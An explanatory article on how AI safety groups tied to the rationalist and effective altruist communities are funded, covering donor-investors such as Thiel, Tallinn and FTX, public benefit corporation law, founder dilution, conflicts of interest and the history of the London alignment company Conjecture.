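# Rationalist-community AI safety organisations that turned to business: funding, credibility and conflicts of interest

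## The community, its organisations and how they are paid

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and institutions that grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, and the blogs that preceded it. Its members try to reason better, mostly by using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many of them worried early on that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe. Several of the first organisations devoted to AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, came from this network. For years they relied on donations. Since about 2021, some have taken investors' money, sold products or become companies, while others have remained charities but depend on donors whose wealth is in AI companies. Anyone who relies on these groups to warn about AI or inspect it has reason to ask how much their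 funding influences their advice.

The rationalist community has no membership list. *Rationalist movement*, an online encyclopedia entry, records a 2016 definition by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose site Slate Star Codex became a second meeting place. He defined the community as the people who met through reading LessWrong and who tend to spend time together, online and sometimes in person. By this definition, someone who accepted every argument on the forum but knew none of these people would be outside the community.

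Effective altruism (EA) began outside the rationalist community. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. Roughly, effective altruists wanted to do good efficiently, while rationalists wanted to think clearly, and a fair number of people wanted both. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a personal essay from 2025, reports that a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as effective altruists. It also reports that 7% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had discovered the movement through LessWrong, more than through GiveWell and Giving What We Can combined. The two communities overlap a lot in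 the San Francisco Bay Area and hardly at all in some other cities.

Those surveys cover only people who chose to respond, and they don't track funding, where the two movements are harder to separate. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Nearly all of it came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The foundation's founders and early staff were sympathetic to EA, which is why it funded AI safety work years before other large donors did. So a group with rationalist founders may well have depended on EA money.

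### What ties an organisation to the community

The strongest tie is through founders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, does research on AI risk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, began in 2012 as an offshoot of MIRI. LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum, are another tie. Researchers publish there, argue in the comments, and sometimes find their next employer.

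Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, also owns Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where it hosts conferences, researchers and training programmes. In a funding appeal on the donation site Manifund, Lightcone claimed credit for a style of shared office that "heavily influenced" two other AI safety workspaces, Constellation and FAR Labs. Because it was raising money, it had an incentive to overstate its influence, but researchers from different groups clearly do share desks and conference rooms.

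The organisations are also linked through their donors. Lightcone helped build the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme for work on large-scale risks, uses to allocate its grants. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, also worked on it. Another programme, Lightspeed Grants, used the same technology. The two programmes have together distributed more than $100 million, according to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone opened to other philanthropists in 2026. The same small group of people therefore supplied the community's forum, some of its office space and some of the software used to distribute grants.

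These ties vary widely in strength. Some of the groups whose moves into business matter most are linked to the community only by a shared donor or by staff who read the forum. TNW reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI model could do, received $36,566,000 from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grant ties Redwood to a foundation with EA roots, but it doesn't show that anyone who works at Redwood is a rationalist or an effective altruist.

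### Where the money comes from

A grant is money given for a specific purpose. The donor gets no shares or repayment, only a report and perhaps the option not to renew. Grants therefore suit research that nobody will buy, but they are slow and uncertain. Applicants for charitable funding wait more than six months for a decision on average, according to Lightcone Commons, though it is advertising a faster alternative. A group with two or three large donors can lose half its budget when one of them withdraws for reasons unrelated to the group.

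An organisation can sell services to clients, such as a conference venue, a training course or a test of an AI model before release. It can also sell products to customers, who mostly don't care what else it does with the money. In both cases the income lasts only while someone finds the work worth paying for, and what clients want can come to differ from what the organisation set out to do. If an AI developer pays an organisation to examine the developer's own model, the organisation's next contract depends on the company it is examining.

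A company can also sell shares, which entitle the buyer to part of its future profits and usually to votes. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies. They expect most of these investments to fail, so they need a few to succeed enormously. A group that takes venture capital therefore commits itself to trying to become large. A safety lab with thirty staff that could cover its costs indefinitely through a modest consulting business would be a poor venture investment, though it would work well as a charity.

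Most organisations combine donations with earned income. By Lightcone Infrastructure's account, rents covered 70% of Lighthaven's costs in its first year, and donations covered the rest. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. Lightcone's grant platform charges donors 5% of what they give through it. On a grant of $1 million, $30,000 goes to the platform and $20,000 to the people who evaluate applications. An organisation's legal form does not determine its sources of income, because charities may charge fees and companies may receive gifts. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* invites applications from for-profit organisations as well as charities. It also offers fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers money on someone's behalf, to individuals whose work counts as charitable.

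### What directors owe, and to whom

An organisation's legal form determines what the people in charge must do with its money. The rules below are American, mostly from Delaware law.

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and they can't pay out a surplus to themselves or anyone else. Donors who feel cheated usually have no right to sue, and enforcement falls to the state's attorney general. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later put a profit-making company underneath it. In December 2024 it proposed to free that company from the non-profit's control. Opponents therefore wrote a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, and in May 2025 the chairman of the non-profit's board announced that the non-profit would keep control, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades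 AI companies on safety. The restructuring went through that October on those terms. Outside pressure had changed the plan, but the company still got much of what it wanted.

An ordinary company doesn't need a mission. The Delaware Code allows its founding charter to state its purpose as any lawful activity. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors may consider employees, customers or the public, but only so far as doing so serves the shareholders' financial interests. When directors sell control of the company, they must run a process reasonably designed to get the best price, a rule lawyers call *Revlon* after the case that produced it. Shareholders enforce these duties by suing the directors or voting them out.

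Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 as a form between a nonprofit and an ordinary company. A PBC is a for-profit company whose shareholders can take dividends and sell their shares, but its charter must name a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit in the charter. The law sets no weights for these, so a board may comply whether it gives safety a lot of weight or rather little.

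Enforcement is weak. The directors owe no legal duty to the people the company is intended to benefit, so a member of the public can't sue. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less) can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. They lose if the decision was informed and disinterested, unless it was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it needn't show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require that. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* quotes Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor, who told Reuters that the form "doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it".

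A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission, despite having quite different legal structures. She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces them to keep raising capital. If she is right about the cause, her conclusion may not apply to a research group with twenty staff and no huge computing bill, but it would start to apply once the group took on investors who expected it to grow.

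### How founders lose control

Suppose three founders set up a safety lab and split 2.7 million shares between them. The lab raises money in three rounds, each time issuing a different investor enough new shares to make up a quarter of the enlarged company. The founders never sell a share.

| Stage | New shares | Total shares | Founders' stake | Founders' votes if each of their shares carries ten |
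|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.7 million | 100% | 100% |
| Round 1 | 0.9 million | 3.6 million | 75% | 97% |
| Round 2 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | 56% | 93% |
| Round 3 | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 42% | 88% |

Each round multiplies the founders' stake by three quarters, so after three rounds it falls to 42%, not 25%. With one vote per share, the founders can still choose the whole board by themselves at 56%, and nobody can sell the lab without their consent, because the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires both the board's decision and a majority vote of shareholders to sell substantially everything a company owns. Removing a public benefit from the charter used to need more than a simple majority, but Delaware abolished that requirement in 2020.

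At 42% the founders can no longer do any of this alone, and neither can anyone else. The three investors now hold about 14%, 19% and 25%, so they can outvote the founders only if all three vote together, and any one of them can give the founders a majority. But investors who disagree about most things tend to agree about a very good offer. Suppose a large AI developer bids three times the lab's last valuation because it wants the researchers for work on capabilities, and the founders refuse. If all three investors want to sell, they can elect a new board with their 58% of the votes, and the new board can recommend the deal. It therefore matters a lot who the investors are, because a single one who cares about the lab's purpose could stop the sale by siding with the founders.

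Special voting shares change the result. If each founder share carries ten votes, the founders own 42% of the company but cast 88% of the votes. Even with two votes per founder share, they would cast 59%. They would still get only 42% of the proceeds from a sale, but a sale would need their agreement. Such shares protect the founders' judgement, good or bad. If the founders want to sell, investors who want to save the mission can't stop them. The alternative is to give votes to people with no stake in the price, as Anthropic has done with a trust that can elect a majority of its board.

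Shareholder votes also matter less when a company has run out of cash. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) describes the case of MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 it was about to breach a promise to its creditors to keep $17 million in the bank. Two of those creditors, who already owned a quarter of its shares, offered to lend more under a rescue deal that let them convert about $109 million of existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, against $15.50 in the last funding round. Full conversion would raise their stake to about 85%. Even before converting any debt, they would get seven board seats, a majority, and a veto over new shares, mergers, charter changes and the hiring and firing of managers. Holders of more than half of the shares objected and demanded a vote, but the board's special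 committee approved the deal without one.

Some of the shareholders sued, and in July 2026 the court dismissed the case. It held that PBC directors are not bound by the duty to seek the best price, because they must balance price against other interests. Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the ruling, since the shareholders had made large concessions and had challenged only the search for a better price. Even so, a safety company's directors now have a stronger legal basis for refusing the highest bidder, though the same protection covered directors who handed a company to its lenders.

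### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone's money, job or relationships could sway a judgement that other people rely on. A grantmaker who owns shares in an AI company and decides which of that company's critics to fund has a financial conflict. A researcher who is testing a developer's model and hopes to be hired by that developer has a professional conflict, even though no money has changed hands. Personal conflicts come from friendship, marriage, shared houses and old quarrels. In the Bay Area, where many rationalists both live and work together, personal conflicts are hard to avoid and seldom appear in public filings.

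These conflicts of interest don't prove bias. An outsider can often establish a conflict from a share register or a job history, but showing that it has biased someone's judgement takes more evidence, such as a pattern of decisions that favours the person's interest and that the merits don't explain. For example, Lightcone Commons pays its grant evaluators 2% of the money donors entrust to them, so evaluators gain by pleasing donors. This doesn't show that any evaluator has recommended a bad grant, and the platform publishes the fee, so donors can allow for it.

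The law often counts fewer things as conflicts of interest than ordinary speech does. In Delaware, a PBC director's shares in the company do not by themselves create a conflict when she weighs profit against the public benefit, unless they would do so in an ordinary company. Yet a director with most of her savings in those shares stands to lose money if the board chooses safety over revenue. MPower's board was more cautious about a different kind of tie. The two directors nominated by one of the lenders stood aside from the decision, although the court observed that nomination alone would not have made them conflicted.

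### Four questions about motive

When a safety group becomes a business, its founders usually explain that the change will help the mission. They may be right, and they may be sincere, but founders who mainly wanted the money would write much the same announcement. Four questions rely less on anyone's word:

1. What had happened to the group's grants before it changed?
2. Would a firm indifferent to safety have built the same product?
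3. How much safety research continued afterwards?
4. Who could refuse profitable but harmful work?

Even if a group lost its main donor in March and registered a company in June, a shortage of grants may not explain the change. The donor may have left because it had heard about the plan, or the group may have stopped applying for grants once it had decided to start a company. Healthy grants before the change count against simple shortage, but whether they were enough depends on what the group wanted to do. ITPro reports that OpenAI received $137 million in donations as a non-profit and created its profit-making arm in 2019 after estimating that its goal would take $10 billion. This could be described as a shortage of grants or as a decision to attempt something no grant would cover.

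A company's product is evidence of its founders' concern for safety if it makes commercial sense only to someone worried about AI risk. A product that any sensible start-up would have built isn't evidence of that concern, though the founders may still mean to spend the profits on research. This test is less reliable now that safety products sell. Once banks and AI developers will pay for tools that monitor AI models, a firm with no interest in preventing catastrophe also has a reason to build them.

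Comparing an organisation's papers, researchers or budget before and after a change shows whether its safety work survived, though it may miss private work for clients. The comparison can't show whether anyone intended the result, because a sincere founder can run out of money and cut the research, while a cynical one can keep publishing to attract customers. It is useful when the founders had said the business would pay for research, since one can then check whether it did.

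To find out who could refuse profitable but harmful work, one can check the charter, the board and the votes. This question is the easiest of the four to check when the documents are public, and answering it doesn't require guessing anyone's state of mind. But the answer shows only who has the power to refuse. Founders with 88% of the votes can accept or reject any contract. A refusal that cost the company substantial money would be far better evidence of willingness to refuse than a clause in a charter, but companies rarely publish the contracts they turned down.

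## Donors who were also investors, 2000 to 2022

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Private donors funded it. Two of the most generous early donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also bought shares in DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google now owns. They were the first important donor-investors, people who both give to AI safety groups and own shares in AI companies. By 2022 donor-investors had also provided most of Anthropic's early funding, in far larger sums.

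### Thiel, Tallinn and the Singularity Institute

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began by matching donations up to $100,000 in a drive that ended in February 2006, and he joined the institute's board of advisers the same month, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a February 2011 interview, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, though Karnofsky (2011) noted that the figures were rough. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 in gifts from the Thiel Foundation. It includes the foundation among past supporters, which means the foundation had given little or nothing for at least five years.

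Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, came to the institute because its argument worried him. In March 2009 he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had also spent several days going round the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and hadn't found one. At the end of 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match other people's gifts up to $125,000. He wrote in the appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, that humanity would get only one attempt at handing control to machines, and that he knew of no organisation in his part of the world taking this as seriously. MIRI credited him with $1,085,447 in an older copy of its donor list and with $1,631,447 by April 2026, counting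 matching funds. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI another $3,372,000.

In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Tallinn to ask what the institute had produced. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn replied that he knew little of its research and valued it mostly for having pointed out the problem. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, also took part in the conversation, according to Timelines Wiki. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, and Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic in 2021.

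Karnofsky had already asked the institute's staff, in the February interview, why they didn't sell anything. He argued that if they had rare insight into AI, they could earn money and show outsiders they were competent by selling harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff answered that spreading generally useful knowledge about how to build AI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky thought they were being too cautious, but translation was a poor example of a harmless product. In 2017, Google researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots.

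Michael Vassar, the institute's president, left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, which sold wealthy clients custom reviews of the medical literature. Tallinn was involved and Thiel put in $500,000, according to Timelines Wiki. MetaMed did not risk speeding up AI, but someone with no interest in AI safety could have started the same company.

### Shares in DeepMind

DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the institute. In 2010 two of them, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, were looking for money and went to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hassabis has called Thiel the company's first "major" investor. Yudkowsky therefore helped one of the most important AI labs raise money while he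 was warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, owned 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares, or 27%. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* takes these numbers from the British company register. The fund had more shares than any one founder, but fewer than the three founders together. At the reported price of $600 million, its stake was worth about $164 million, roughly a hundred times what Thiel's foundation has given MIRI. Some of that money belonged to the fund's investors, and the register doesn't include the price the fund paid, so Thiel's profit can't be calculated from the register.

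Tallinn's stake was much smaller. By his own account, his investment fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth perhaps $6 million at the sale. He was also a director, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

Neither man could steer the company alone. Founders Fund had a board seat, but a DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse Nigeria that the founders always held a majority on the board. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, and Hassabis talked him out of it. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to another review of Mallaby's book, on LessWrong. The reviewer adds that DeepMind sold itself to Google because it was increasingly short of money.

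### A grant with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gained a say in OpenAI without buying shares. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, equal to about a fifth of all the donations OpenAI received as a non-profit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

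OpenAI first asked the foundation to fund safety research, and the foundation responded with this broader plan. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if AI that could transform the world arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks.

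According to the same page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These disclosures were unusually frank, and they let readers treat the foundation's praise of OpenAI's leaders with some caution. But they didn't change who made the decision. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising partners largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It didn't say whether those two had advised on this grant, or whether someone without personal ties had made the final choice. It also planned to review after three years whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, but Karnofsky, the person best placed to answer, would have been assessing his own work on the board.

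In the foundation's defence, it expected existing friendships to be useful because they would make communication easier. A grantmaker with no friends at OpenAI in 2017 would have known much less about it. Excluding everyone with a conflict might well have made the decision more impartial but left it to people who understood the subject less.

It's hard to tell what Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board achieved. Two years into the grant, OpenAI created its profit-making arm. In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group had left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Karnofsky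 may have prevented worse decisions without outsiders hearing about it, but some of the people whose presence had made OpenAI look like a good partner had concluded that they couldn't fix it from inside.

### Anthropic's first $704 million

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round, a $124 million Series A, on 28 May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, thus became a shareholder in Anthropic. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had been engaged to Open Philanthropy's director when the foundation disclosed its ties to OpenAI.

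Anthropic's Series B followed on 29 April 2022 and raised $580 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Anthropic had about 40 employees. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the round. Anthropic also named Tallinn as an investor, as well as Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had given MIRI $132,226.

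FTX supplied $500 million, or 86%, of Anthropic's funding round and received a stake of about 7.8%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, which dates the purchase to 2021. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX's shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried could only advise Anthropic's founders.

### Did the money help or hurt?

When Semafor interviewed Tallinn in April 2023, he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. He assumes that a promising AI company will raise the money it wants anyway, so an investor who cares about safety can take part of the round without increasing the total. As a shareholder, that investor can question the founders in private and, unlike an ordinary venture fund, spend any profits on safety research.

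The argument that an investor's money only displaced other money undercuts the argument that it gave him influence. He can say he didn't speed AI up only if someone else would have invested instead, and in that case the founders don't need him and can ignore his advice.

Tallinn took no board seat at Anthropic, though he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic didn't sign it. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Semafor that the company never signs petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said. He still thought Anthropic much more careful than its rivals and credited it with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he no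 longer believed that careful companies could keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train new models.

Tallinn has since defended the decision to invest, mostly by pointing to the returns. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would have changed little, and that his giving grows with his wealth. He also argues that AI shares rise most when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety groups will need money most. He concedes that the difficulty of selling shares in a private company is a large weakness, because the profits may arrive too late to help if AI becomes dangerous very soon. He can also give without waiting for a return. Fortune (2020) reported that he had donated 350 units of the cryptocurrency ether to Faculty AI, a London company he had previously backed, for work on present-day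 problems such as algorithmic bias.

FTX's Anthropic stake shows how the plan to spend the returns on safety can fail even when the investment does well. FTX paid $500 million for the stake, which passed to its bankruptcy estate after it collapsed in November 2022. The estate sold two-thirds of the shares for $884 million in March 2024 (Unchained) and later sold the rest for about $452 million (Patrick, *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*). The proceeds, more than $1.3 billion in total, were for FTX's creditors rather than AI safety. The estate also missed the much larger gains before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026.

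Critics accuse the donor-investors of speeding up the technology they feared. Tallinn had the same worry about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could make everyone move faster. Anthropic could probably have replaced his money, since Schmidt, who was not part of the safety community, invested in the same round, and Google put in $300 million within two years.

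It is harder to argue that Bankman-Fried's $500 million made little difference. Anthropic's announcements of its first two rounds name no venture capital firm, possibly because the founders wanted to keep profit-driven investors out, as Tallinn believes, or because such investors weren't yet offering enough. ChatGPT was still seven months away, and few people were likely to invest that much in a company of 40 researchers. If money from the safety community sped up Anthropic's growth, most of that money probably came from FTX.

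A respected investor's name can also reassure people who are deciding whether to work for a company. Tallinn accepts that his involvement may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. The cryptographer Wei Dai, a longtime participant in LessWrong discussions, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn also hesitated to signal approval, and discussed this with Yudkowsky before investing. Williams (2026) extends the worry about bias to the whole movement, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies.

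### The collapse of FTX

On 10 November 2022, the whole staff of the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave money to AI safety and related causes, resigned. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Any group that had hired researchers expecting one of these grants now had to find other money to pay them.

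Groups that had already received FTX money also risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets an estate sue to recover payments from the two years before a bankruptcy if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A charity that accepted a gift cannot defend itself, as a supplier usually can, by showing that it delivered goods. Even groups that had not been sued therefore had good reason to leave FTX money unspent. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to return about $26.8 million. In October 2023 FTX's estate asked the bankruptcy court for help in getting information from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, about $6.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022.

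Other donors couldn't easily fill the gap. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its standards for grants aimed at the long-term future, because more good projects were competing for its money. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of Moskovitz's fortune, also lost more than 60% of their value during 2022. So even a safety group that had never dealt with Bankman-Fried could find grants harder to get.

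FTX's collapse gave safety groups a strong reason to look for paying customers, but the evidence that it drove particular groups into business is mostly circumstantial. It can't explain why Conjecture became a business, because that London alignment company, in which Sam Bankman-Fried had invested, chose to raise money from investors while FTX still looked rich.

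## Conjecture: a venture-funded alignment lab, 2022 to 2026

Conjecture was a London company that set out to pay for alignment research by selling software. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from technology investors, and had at least 22 staff by mid-2023. In March 2026 Leahy announced that it was closing. Conjecture was never a charity, so it had no charitable purpose to abandon. But its founders explained publicly at the start why they thought a business would serve safety better than grants, and outsiders can compare that explanation with what followed.

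Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that they had started online with Leo Gao in July 2020. Its first aim was to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not released for download. In June 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-J, then the largest open model of its kind, and in February 2022 it released the bigger GPT-NeoX. Leahy argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study. Emad Mostaque recruited much of the first team of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, from EleutherAI's chat server. He later said the group had split in two, with the people working on capabilities at Stability and the people working on alignment at Conjecture.

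Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. The three founders were working together by late 2021, though they date the company's formation to March 2022, when it had five employees. Conjecture was part of the rationalist community in most important respects. Its researchers published on the Alignment Forum, it accepted forum posts as job applications, and during a month-long visit to the Bay Area in 2022, as many as eleven of its staff worked from Lightcone's offices on a single day.

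### Why the founders wanted investors

In its launch statement of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) called a for-profit company with products the best option it had considered. It said that investment could grow quickly, and that appealing to more investors would make it easier to pick ones who supported its mission. The founders kept complete control. In the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the company added that it had told its investors it never wanted to give up that control, even if it went public.

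The next day Leahy took questions in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), a thread on LessWrong. Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, asked why a safety group should sell anything. He wrote that donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money, that products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that profitable ones tend to speed up the race between AI companies.

Leahy replied that charitable funders had attached more strings to their money than Silicon Valley investors did. He said the charitable funders were good at small and medium grants, but Conjecture wanted an eight-figure sum straight away for an unproven team with unusual research ideas. The FTX Future Fund, he added, hadn't existed when the founders began. Separate teams would build subscription software on Conjecture's own language models so that the alignment researchers could carry on undisturbed.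 He wrote that in AI "the economic opportunities are falling from the sky like candy", and he didn't think the company would need to push capabilities forward, because existing models could support far more products than anyone had built.

Leahy wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to use a billion dollars to set up many small teams, each pursuing a different approach to alignment. Grants in 2022 could comfortably have supported a lab of ten people but not one on this scale, so Conjecture faced a shortage of grants only if it needed to be so big. Leahy thought it did, because he expected very powerful AI soon and thought alignment research had to grow fast to keep up. He also said he would have changed the plan if Open Philanthropy and FTX had offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

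Perez's worry about a race was harder to answer. Conjecture's website described it as an artificial general intelligence company, meaning one concerned with AI that could match people at most intellectual work. When another commenter objected, Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. He admitted that he had no reliable way to prove to other AI companies that Conjecture wasn't competing with them, beyond saying so and behaving accordingly. Someone else asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity's interests if it built a powerful and controllable AI. Leahy cited his own record and pledged to remain in control. This was a reasonable answer if the founders were trustworthy, but outsiders had no way to enforce it.

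### About $10 million, raised once

Conjecture's named investors were Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; the start-up investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher; and Sam Bankman-Fried. Some of them later backed Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work.

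Sources differ mainly on when Conjecture raised its money. The fullest outside examination of the company, from June 2023, reported roughly $10 million in 2022 and mentioned no later round. An undated online profile, also titled *Conjecture*, lists a Series A of more than $10 million in 2023. The profile probably gives the wrong year for the same money, in which case the two figures should not be added to make more than $20 million. Leahy was already describing an investment of about eight figures in April 2022, when the company had just named its backers, and $10 million is the smallest eight-figure sum. Conjecture's hiring also slowed in 2023, reportedly because it couldn't raise enough money, which would be surprising if it had just doubled its funding.

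Conjecture had chosen investors over donors in the spring of 2022, but by the summer it was trying to raise more money from donors, or at least donor-like investors, who cared about safety. In August it discussed its plans in a private channel with the staff of the FTX Future Fund and about fifteen regrantors, whom the fund had authorised to recommend grants on their own judgement. Funders linked to EA gave Conjecture some money, though much less than it had first asked for.

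### A harsh review by the founders themselves

Conjecture's early research was mostly about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. Conjecture's researchers proposed studying polytopes instead, which are regions of a network's internal activity where the network behaves like one linear formula. They found that these regions mixed unrelated concepts less than neurons did.

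Two people who shared the pseudonym janus wrote Conjecture's most popular work. They argued that a language model is better understood as a simulator that can produce many different characters depending on its input than as an agent with its own goals. Conjecture also ran Refine, a programme for new researchers that was meant to produce radically different approaches to alignment but did not do so.

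In November 2022 the founders and a colleague, Chris Scammell, reviewed the company's first eight months and concluded that most of their efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022, *Conjecture*). They wrote that the polytope work had so far been of negligible practical use, and that experienced researchers had not found the simulator idea helpful, although newcomers may have. The review is unusually good evidence about the research, because the company still needed money and so had a strong incentive to present its results more favourably.

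Their account of the fundraising deserves more caution. Leahy and colleagues wrote that they had concentrated on the established alignment funders, which took far longer than they expected, and had spent months making their research easier for funders to follow. They concluded that alignment funders couldn't support their plans to grow and that they should have built products and approached venture capitalists sooner. But funders who judged Conjecture's results as its founders did would have had a good reason to say no. Alignment funders may have had too little money, or too few of them may have been convinced by Conjecture's work, and the founders would have found it hard to tell which.

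The review came out twelve days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The founders didn't blame the collapse for their turn to products, noting that alignment money had already been tight before it. They were already building demonstrations under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, and testing which ones people liked. They repeated that no product would require a model more advanced than the best existing one.

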